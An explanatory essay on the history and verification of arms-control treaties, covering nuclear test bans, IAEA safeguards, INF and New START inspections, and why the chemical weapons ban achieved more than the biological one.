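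In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspection visits a year and Washington asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Khrushchev thought he had already met the American terms, because he understood an American negotiator to have said that two to four would be enough. The Americans denied this. The two governments based their numbers on how much doubt they could tolerate, and in Moscow's case how much spying, rather than on seismology. They also disagreed about how inspectors would work, so agreeing on five visits might not have produced a treaty.

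In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each could detect the banned tests from outside the others' territory with satellites, aircraft that sampled the air, and underwater microphones, so the treaty needed no inspectors and has none. It reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States moved its testing underground and conducted most of its nuclear tests after signing.

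Scientific advances later made nuclear tests much easier to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 comes with a worldwide network of sensors, which detected North Korea's first test in 2006 even though the explosion was smaller than a thousand tons of TNT and the network was unfinished. The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. Governments can still dispute whether very small explosions took place. American officials accuse China of resuming testing, and the two governments discussed the matter quietly during 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

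### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only five states meet this definition. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Any member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

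Many governments accepted this unequal treaty partly because of the promises of disarmament and civilian nuclear technology. A country without nuclear weapons also benefits from its neighbours' promises not to acquire them, which may matter more to its safety than anything the United States or Russia does. It can rely on those promises much more if somebody checks that they are being kept.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, does the checking. Each member without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material and let the agency audit it. The method resembles a stock check in a warehouse. The operator of a plant records the material it held at the start of a period, what came in, what went out, and what it holds at the end:

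material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors verify these figures by counting, weighing and taking samples. They also put seals on containers and install cameras so they do not have to measure everything again at each visit.

The result is never exactly zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, so the agency needs a standard for how large a loss matters. It uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. Inspectors aim to detect a loss sooner if the material would need less work before it could be used in a bomb.

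| Material | Significant quantity | Aim: detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Some critics argue that a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less, so the agency's thresholds are too high.

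Accounting works very well at an ordinary power station, where inspectors can count the large, numbered fuel assemblies, but badly at the biggest plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. Suppose one of these plants handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, which is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Balancing the accounts monthly, with the same percentage error, reduces the detectable loss to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. The agency therefore has to rely heavily on cameras, seals and constantly present inspectors at such plants.

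Some proposals to track AI chips are modeled on the IAEA's system for tracking uranium, which depends on starting with a complete list of the uranium that exists.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq showed that inspectors can miss a secret nuclear programme if they check only what a country declares. It had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found it all there. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to search anywhere in the country. They discovered a secret programme that employed thousands of people and was trying to enrich uranium in several ways, including with huge electromagnets of a type used in the Manhattan Project. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. In June 1991, Iraqi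 guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment.

The accounts of Iraq's nuclear material were accurate, but they covered only what Iraq had declared. The IAEA checked that states did not divert declared material, but had little means of finding out whether they also had undeclared material.

In 1997 the agency's board adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that sign it must also report their uranium mines, their fuel research, and their manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces and send the dust to laboratories, where a few particles may reveal what a plant has enriched and how far. More than 140 states now have a protocol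 in force, but the states that cause most concern can decline it or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

Better detection does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Laboratory analysis in 1992 indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its reactors for eight years and then broke down, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Perry World House judges that American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities have not settled the matter there either.

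### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Sixty-three years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia in the 1990s.

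The gap between 20 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful", partly to win support for a test ban. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb had good reasons not to. Sweden ran a weapons research programme in the 1950s and gave it up in the 1960s, before the treaty took effect, because of its cost and opposition at home. West Germany and Japan had American protection and did not ratify the treaty until 1975 and 1976.

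South Korea is a more informative case because alliance, pressure and treaty acted together there. Its government began secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew an army division and seemed likely to withdraw more. The United States found out and made clear that the work put the whole alliance at risk. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and then cancelled its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium. Taiwan pursued similar work after it had joined the treaty, and stopped only under American pressure, first in the 1970s and again in 1988.

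In the hard cases, then, a powerful ally's threats and guarantees probably mattered more than signing the treaty. They work only on states that depend on the ally, and the United States had no comparable influence over North Korea. The treaty did more for the large majority of countries, which had some interest in nuclear weapons but no urgent need of them, because it let each forgo them with reasonable confidence that its neighbours were doing the same. It also helped in the hard cases, since inspectors' findings gave Washington evidence, and when a state broke its promise, Washington could object on grounds that other governments would accept.

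### Counting missiles

The superpowers chose limits on their own forces that they could check. In their first agreement on offensive nuclear weapons, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. However, satellite photographs of silos could not show how many warheads each missile could carry.

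Mikhail Gorbachev accepted much more intrusive inspection in the INF Treaty of 1987 than any Soviet leader before him. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, 1,846 of them Soviet, with the other side's inspectors present. Each could inspect the other's missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Teams of inspectors lived outside one missile factory in each country and checked what came out. The factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one, so the American inspectors had equipment to X-ray the containers.

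Banning the missiles completely made the inspectors' job simpler. They did not need an exact count, because a single missile would have been a violation. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made counter-accusations about American launchers in Europe. By then the treaty no longer gave either side the right to inspect. The United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, could build such missiles without limit.

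New START, signed in 2010, limited weapons that both sides intended to keep. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, deployed or not (Good Authority, *As New START expires, what's next?*). The warhead limit was about 30% below that of the previous treaty, from 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Each bomber counted as one warhead although it could carry many, so the real totals were somewhat higher. The limits excluded warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons.

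Each side could make 18 on-site inspections a year, and the two exchanged full data twice a year, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*. Up to ten of these inspections were at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors arrived at short notice with a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and they picked one missile to check. The hosts opened it with the warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

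Inspecting one missile per visit is a good way to catch cheating on a scale that might change the military balance, especially when satellites and the exchanged data provide a cross-check, but it is poor at catching minor cheating. Suppose a country had secretly put extra warheads on one in 20 of its missiles, and inspectors chose ten at random each year. They would have a 40% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the country had overloaded one in five, the chance would be 89%.

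The system never faced a large violation, but it lost its inspections, which stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, although President Putin promised to keep to the limits, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. American intelligence then had to estimate what inspectors had once counted. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the US government's compliance report for 2024, which judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. A small excess over the limit of 1,550 would have been militarily trivial, but the United States could no longer be sure whether there had been one.

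### A ban without the nuclear powers

Governments that saw no progress on disarmament grew impatient with the five recognised nuclear states and wrote their own ban, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text. The Netherlands, the only NATO country in the negotiations, voted against it, and the nine nuclear-armed states did not take part. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

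Like Gromyko's 1946 proposal, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons puts prohibition first and leaves the machinery for checking disarmament until later. A nuclear-armed state may destroy its weapons and then join, or join first and destroy them by an agreed deadline. Either way, an international authority would verify the result, but the members have not yet chosen one. Members must keep whatever IAEA inspections they already accept, but those without the Additional Protocol need not adopt it. Critics in the nuclear-armed states call these provisions too weak. The criticism is fair, but stronger inspection clauses would hardly have persuaded those governments to sign.

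Supporters hope instead to make nuclear weapons disreputable, so that over many years allied governments, banks and eventually the nuclear powers come under pressure at home. So far the treaty has had more practical effect for the victims of past tests. At the review conference that ended in December 2026, its members agreed on help for communities harmed by testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

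### Where the treaties stand at the end of 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without inspections. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Russia said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Deployed arsenals may therefore not have changed much so far, but neither side can now inspect the other, and either could load stored warheads onto existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START, warned the Senate that Russia might do this faster than the United States.

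American officials want a treaty that includes Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. New START covered neither, and adding them would be hard. Short-range warheads are small and mostly in storage, so inspectors would have to enter places that no treaty has ever opened to them. China replied in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage because the United States and Russia, which have far larger arsenals, should cut theirs first.

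The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its members have not agreed on a joint document since 2010. The review conference of May 2026 failed mainly over a paragraph on Iran, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conference's president then tried to salvage a decision on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Delegates seeking a compromise had already dropped a good deal, including calls for a successor to New START and, according to the United Nations record, a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Earlier review conferences also failed without a rush to leave the treaty, and inspections do not depend on the conferences. The next one is due in 2031.

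On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) was skeptical, noting that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. Xi repeated that the world should eventually destroy all nuclear weapons, but he left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

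## Why did the chemical weapons ban achieve more than the biological one?

The five recognised nuclear powers kept their nuclear weapons, but all of them have promised by treaty to own no chemical or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 impose similar bans. International inspectors have watched eight countries destroy every weapon they declared under the chemical treaty. But the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history while it was a party to the BWC, which gave nobody the right to inspect the programme.

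The chemical convention's advantage over the biological one is that its members have destroyed large stockpiles in front of witnesses and have some means of finding out whether others are keeping their promises. The chemical ban has not done better in every respect, though. Several governments have used chemical weapons since 1945, and Syria did so as a member of the treaty. There is little evidence that any government has used a biological weapon in war in that time, apart from disputed reports such as those from Rhodesia in the 1970s.

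### Why armies held back from gas

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured around a million more. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of such weapons, and many states signed it with large reservations, as Lena Trabucco points out in an essay for the Hoover Institution. Britain, France and the Soviet Union kept the right to use gas against a country that used it first or had not joined. In practice they had promised only not to use gas first, and they kept stocks so that they could retaliate.

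Italy broke the protocol by using gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Most people therefore expected gas in the next European war, and the British government had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the time it began. All the main armies had stocks of gas, but they hardly used it on European battlefields, even when they were losing.

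Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation. In May 1942 Churchill warned publicly that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's chemical experts told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had them too. Later wars fit this explanation well. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s. The victims, like the Ethiopians and the Chinese, had little or no gas to use in reply.

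But both sides could also retaliate for the bombing of cities, and that did not prevent the bombing. When the war began, Britain and Germany both observed limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships, on bombing civilians and on using gas. The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed within about a year, while the limit on gas lasted. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro argues that each armed service escalated with the weapons it already believed in. The German navy believed in submarines and the Royal Air Force in bombers, but neither country's army had much confidence in gas. Gas depended on the weather, slowed an advance and forced an army's own soldiers to fight in masks. The German army also relied on horses, which were hard to protect from gas.

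Low military value cannot be the whole answer either. In the summer of 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, British leaders planned to spray gas on the landing beaches, although this would have broken their promise not to use it first. Evidently they thought gas could be useful and were willing to break the law in an emergency.

Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas had a special moral status. Governments had banned gas shells at the Hague conference of 1899, before any army had them, partly because of an old contempt for poison as a weapon of the weak. On Price's account, this stigma helps explain why armies were so badly prepared to use gas. Officers saw little point in training for a weapon that politicians might never let them use. If Price is right, gas had little military value partly because of the taboo.

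The taboo did not bind everyone. Hitler's government murdered millions of civilians with gas in extermination camps, so moral scruples probably don't explain its restraint on the battlefield. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military planners to consider drenching German cities with gas and told them it was absurd to bring morality into the matter. They replied that gas would not help much and would invite retaliation. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The moral objection probably mattered most in Washington. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, and some American officers wanted to use gas on its island garrisons. But Roosevelt had promised not to use gas first, and the United States never did.

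Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason governments in Europe held back from using gas, and it was enough because gas offered them so little advantage. But this restraint depended on keeping stockpiles, so a government that wanted to abolish the weapons needed some other reason to believe that its enemies would not cheat.

### Nixon's reason for giving up germ weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine itself to defensive research, whatever other countries did. He thought having nuclear weapons was reason enough to do this, and told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

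Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), shows that Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons were more complicated than the common explanation that they were useless. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a biological attack could cover a very large area. Officers still disliked the weapons because they acted slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had other ways to destroy an enemy. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that germ weapons might one day give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing, so it was not in the richest country's interest to show others how to make them. The decision was also popular, because the public was angry about the use of herbicides in Vietnam and about a 1968 accident in Utah that killed thousands of sheep near an army testing ground.

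Britain proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately, since armies valued chemical ones more and would be slower to give them up. The Soviet Union agreed in 1971, and states signed the convention the next year. Its members promise to give up biological weapons and not to help anyone else get them. The ban covers any germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful or protective justification. Members may therefore grow dangerous microbes to make a vaccine, and the ban also applies to microbes discovered after 1972.

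The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors in 1972, and the British thought normal verification of a biological ban was impossible. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it gained something from any Soviet promise, even an unreliable one.

### Biopreparat and the leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet government broke its promise almost at once. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines but did much of its work developing weapons alongside a network of military laboratories. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The convention names the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain as its official custodians. Soviet officials seem to have believed that Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the Americans were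 cheating too.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and for years outsiders could not prove otherwise. Meselson was among the scientists who found the meat story plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to the city. They mapped the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. In *Science* in 1994, they concluded that the spores had come from the laboratory.

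The wider programme became known through people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and its deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. The visits stopped within a few years. Russia kept its military laboratories closed to visitors, while American drug companies resented having Russian officials in their plants. The US government still judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes, which both countries deny.

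Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia used the complaints procedure in 2022, when it asked the Council to investigate American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China supported the request, while three members opposed it and ten abstained.

### Fifty years without inspectors

The Soviet revelations and the discovery of an Iraqi germ-weapons programme after the Gulf War persuaded governments to try again. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

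In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. The American negotiator said the measures would not catch cheats and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the business concern, but defence secrets mattered too. That September *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial parts to see whether a terrorist could do it. Washington considered the work defensive and legal, but inspectors would have asked difficult questions about it.

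Instead of inspectors, the Biological Weapons Convention has a four-person support unit in Geneva that arranges meetings and collects annual reports. Members report on their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. The reports are meant to reduce suspicion, but nobody checks them, and many members do not send one. The most reports sent in any one year is 113, from about three-fifths of the members, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

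Governments did not agree even to discuss verification again until a conference in December 2022, where they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The conference's chair, the Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, said this ended a 21-year deadlock, according to a United Nations record of his remarks. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out the chair's proposal for a second working group, which would meet for about 20 days a year to develop ways of checking compliance. It would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032. The proposal does not include an inspectorate, but it would expand the support unit from four people to seven and create two new bodies to deal with scientific advice and with help for poorer members.

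Members have struggled to agree even on this. They had settled only about half of the text by December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), a newsletter by Richard Guthrie, who has followed the meetings for two decades. By the end of August 2026 they had settled 93.5% of it at least informally, including nearly all of the part on verification, according to Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). But members may withdraw their agreement to any paragraph until they have adopted the whole report.

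Iran and Russia had raised the main objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), while the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The oldest dispute is over trade, where some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and exporters insist on their right to refuse. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also lists these transfer controls among the most contested issues. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, has scheduled the final session for 7–11 December 2026. Bencini warned that the process could collapse without agreement, and Guthrie doubts that members would pay for another four years of talks.

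### How the chemical convention works

Negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, after twelve years of talks, and it took effect in 1997. Only four states remain outside it. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine, policing or protection against gas. The type and amount held must also fit that use. For example, a water company may store chlorine, but an air force that drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon. The rule also covers toxic chemicals nobody has invented yet.

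Inspectors cannot check every chemical in the world, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, which tell them where to look.

| Schedule | What it contains | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known weapons and their closest ingredients, with few or no peaceful uses | A country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Chemicals with some peaceful uses, usually in modest amounts | Companies may make them but may not trade them with non-members |
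| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large amounts | Companies may make them; buyers in non-member states must promise peaceful use |

A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. It must then destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Every year it also declares the civilian plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. It declares the larger plants that make other organic chemicals too, since some of these could switch to making weapons.

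The OPCW has about 500 staff. Before the pandemic it carried out 241 routine inspections of industry a year, from a list of roughly 5,000 sites, so an average site could expect a visit about once in 20 years. Inspectors go much more often to the riskiest sites. A plant with Schedule 2 chemicals gets 48 hours' notice and a plant with Schedule 3 chemicals gets five days. The inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. These visits help to deter a government from misusing its declared factories, but they cannot find a secret one.

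Challenge inspections are meant for secret sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. The suspected country gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it needs 31 votes within 12 hours of the request. The country may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or by limiting the inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. It can also delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. The negotiators accepted this delay because the American government, which had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, had become reluctant to let foreigners into its secret sites.

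No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one might have to reveal how it knew about the site, and might face a request in return. If the inspectors found nothing, the suspected country could claim that they had cleared it. The threat of inspection may still discourage some cheating, but it weakens with each year that passes without a request.

### Why the chemical companies helped

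The main chemical trade associations in the United States, Europe and Japan supported the convention and helped to design its inspections. From the late 1980s, companies let governments hold trial inspections in their plants, and negotiators learned from these how much inspectors could see without learning trade secrets. Companies earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, so they had little to lose from a ban. They also needed to repair their reputation after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a leak from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people, and after news broke that Western firms had supplied Iraq's poison gas factories.

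The convention's restrictions on trade with countries that hadn't joined gave the chemical industry another reason to support it. When the US Senate debated the convention in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association said that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. Several senators thought the convention was impossible to verify, but it passed by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

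Drug and biotechnology companies took a very different view of the biological protocol. A chemical inspector mostly needs to know whether a plant makes what its owner claims. In biotechnology, the valuable secret may be the microbe itself or how a company grows it, and a visitor might learn a lot from one sample. Drug companies already underwent strict inspections by health regulators and saw little to gain from more. They also faced no loss of trade from the protocol comparable to the one that had worried chemical companies.

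### Destroying 72,000 tonnes

Eight countries declared chemical weapons. The convention gave them ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition in the world, as the OPCW (2023) confirmed that day. Inspectors have verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes in all, according to a second OPCW statement (2023).

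Both countries missed their deadlines because destroying old weapons safely was slow and expensive, and people living near the American sites opposed burning them. Other members could tolerate the delay because inspectors on site could see the stocks shrinking. The total excludes most of the weapons Japan left in China in 1945. China says Japan has missed its deadlines for destroying them, as Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports.

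The convention was only one reason for the progress on chemical disarmament. The United States had stopped making chemical weapons before the treaty existed, and in 1990 it agreed with the Soviet Union that both would destroy most of their stocks. Modern armies had good protective equipment, and accurate conventional weapons could do most of what gas could. But the treaty extended disarmament to countries such as India and Albania, and it let everyone see that the two largest owners had kept their promises.

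### Syria

In August 2013 a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400, in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, Syria agreed to join the convention and hand over its weapons, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and foreign ships had carried the last of it away by June 2014, during a civil war. This took threats, diplomacy and inspection together.

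But Syria kept some weapons and went on using gas. Its air force dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns, and in April 2017 it used nerve gas in Khan Shaykhun, where about 90 people died. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own inspectors say who had carried out an attack. The inspectors later blamed the Syrian air force for several more attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights there. American aircraft and missiles struck Syrian targets in 2017 and, with British and French help, in 2018. None of this did much harm to President Assad's government, which survived until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

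Syria's new government invited the inspectors back. In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored the country's rights by consensus (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed the first missile from the old programme, the Syrian state news agency reported (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

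From 2014, the OPCW's experts repeatedly told members that Syria's declaration had gaps, because samples and documents did not match what Syrian officials said. The experts could not find the missing weapons without the government's help, and they had no power to punish it. Even so, members had an official and increasingly detailed record of Syria's violations, which members of the biological weapons treaty never had for Biopreparat.

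### Poisonings and tear gas

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with the same poison. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed what the substance was but did not say where it came from. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and more than 20 countries expelled a total of about 150 Russian officials. Russia denied responsibility.

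Novichoks were not on any schedule in 2018, but using one to kill was already illegal because the ban depends on what a chemical is for. In 2019 the members, including Russia, added them to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules. The following year the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and OPCW laboratories found a related substance that the new entries did not cover. Western governments imposed sanctions, and 45 members sent Russia formal questions, but nobody asked for a challenge inspection. Making a few grams of poison would need only a small laboratory, and inspectors would have had little idea where in Russia to look.

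The allegations about the war in Ukraine involve far more attacks, mostly with less deadly chemicals. Dutch military intelligence reported in July 2025 that Russian drones were dropping gas grenades to drive soldiers out of their trenches and make them easy targets, according to *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), a digest from the Indian defence institute IDSA. The Dutch said that Russia had moved beyond tear gas to a choking agent that can kill in enclosed spaces. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories found tear gas in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front, but the inspectors did not say who had used it. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of the same. Western governments have imposed sanctions on Russian units and officials, and Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council in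 2023.

### Which difference mattered most

Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspections have been vital to the chemical treaty and that the lack of them has undermined the biological one. This is broadly right, but the treaties also differ in other ways, some of which explain why only the chemical one got inspectors.

Military value explains little of the difference. Most armies had lost interest in both kinds of weapon by the time their governments signed the bans, which is largely why the bans were possible. Governments that did see a use for the weapons cheated under both treaties, as the Soviet Union did on the biological ban and Syria did on the chemical one.

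The date of each treaty matters more. Soviet leaders accepted foreign inspectors on their territory only in the late 1980s, in time for the chemical treaty but much too late for the biological one. Timing does not explain everything, however, because the attempt to agree a biological protocol in the 1990s failed even though relations between Washington and Moscow were better than they had been for decades. The technology and the companies that use it must also have mattered.

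A chemical arsenal large enough for a war weighs hundreds or thousands of tonnes. It needs factories, storage sites and filled munitions, which inspectors can count and watch being destroyed. Microbes multiply, so a government can destroy its stock but keep a small sample, then grow more later with the same equipment used to make vaccines. Biological inspections would also expose more company secrets than chemical ones, and governments would learn less from them. For both reasons, it was easy for the drug industry and the American government to oppose them.

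### Can anyone verify a biological ban?

Sceptics go further and argue that biological inspections would be worse than none. Inspectors would visit many legitimate laboratories and miss the one working on weapons, and their reports would make a cheating government look honest. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a country has 500 declared laboratories, one of which secretly works on weapons, and inspectors visit ten at random each year. Their chance of visiting that laboratory is 2% in any year and 18% over ten years. Even if they visited it, they might find nothing, and they would never reach a laboratory that the country had not declared.

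Supporters of inspections reply that random visits would be only one of several checks. The chair's draft from the BWC Working Group also suggests that combining measures could give more credible evidence. If a secret programme had a 20% chance of setting off each of four independent checks, such as declarations, trade records, visits and tips from staff, it would have a 59% chance of setting off at least one. Real checks are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a government would still have to take the risk seriously. Something similar happened in Iraq, where UN inspectors found that the country had imported far more material for growing microbes than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 forced it to admit that it had made biological agents for weapons.

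But Iraq had lost a war, and the inspectors there had powers that no country would accept voluntarily. Ordinary inspections would probably have had a fair chance of exposing something as big as Biopreparat, with its many institutes and thousands of employees, but they would have little chance of exposing a dozen people in one laboratory. That gap seemed minor in 1972, because a weapon fit for war needed a large programme, but it matters more as small teams become able to do more.

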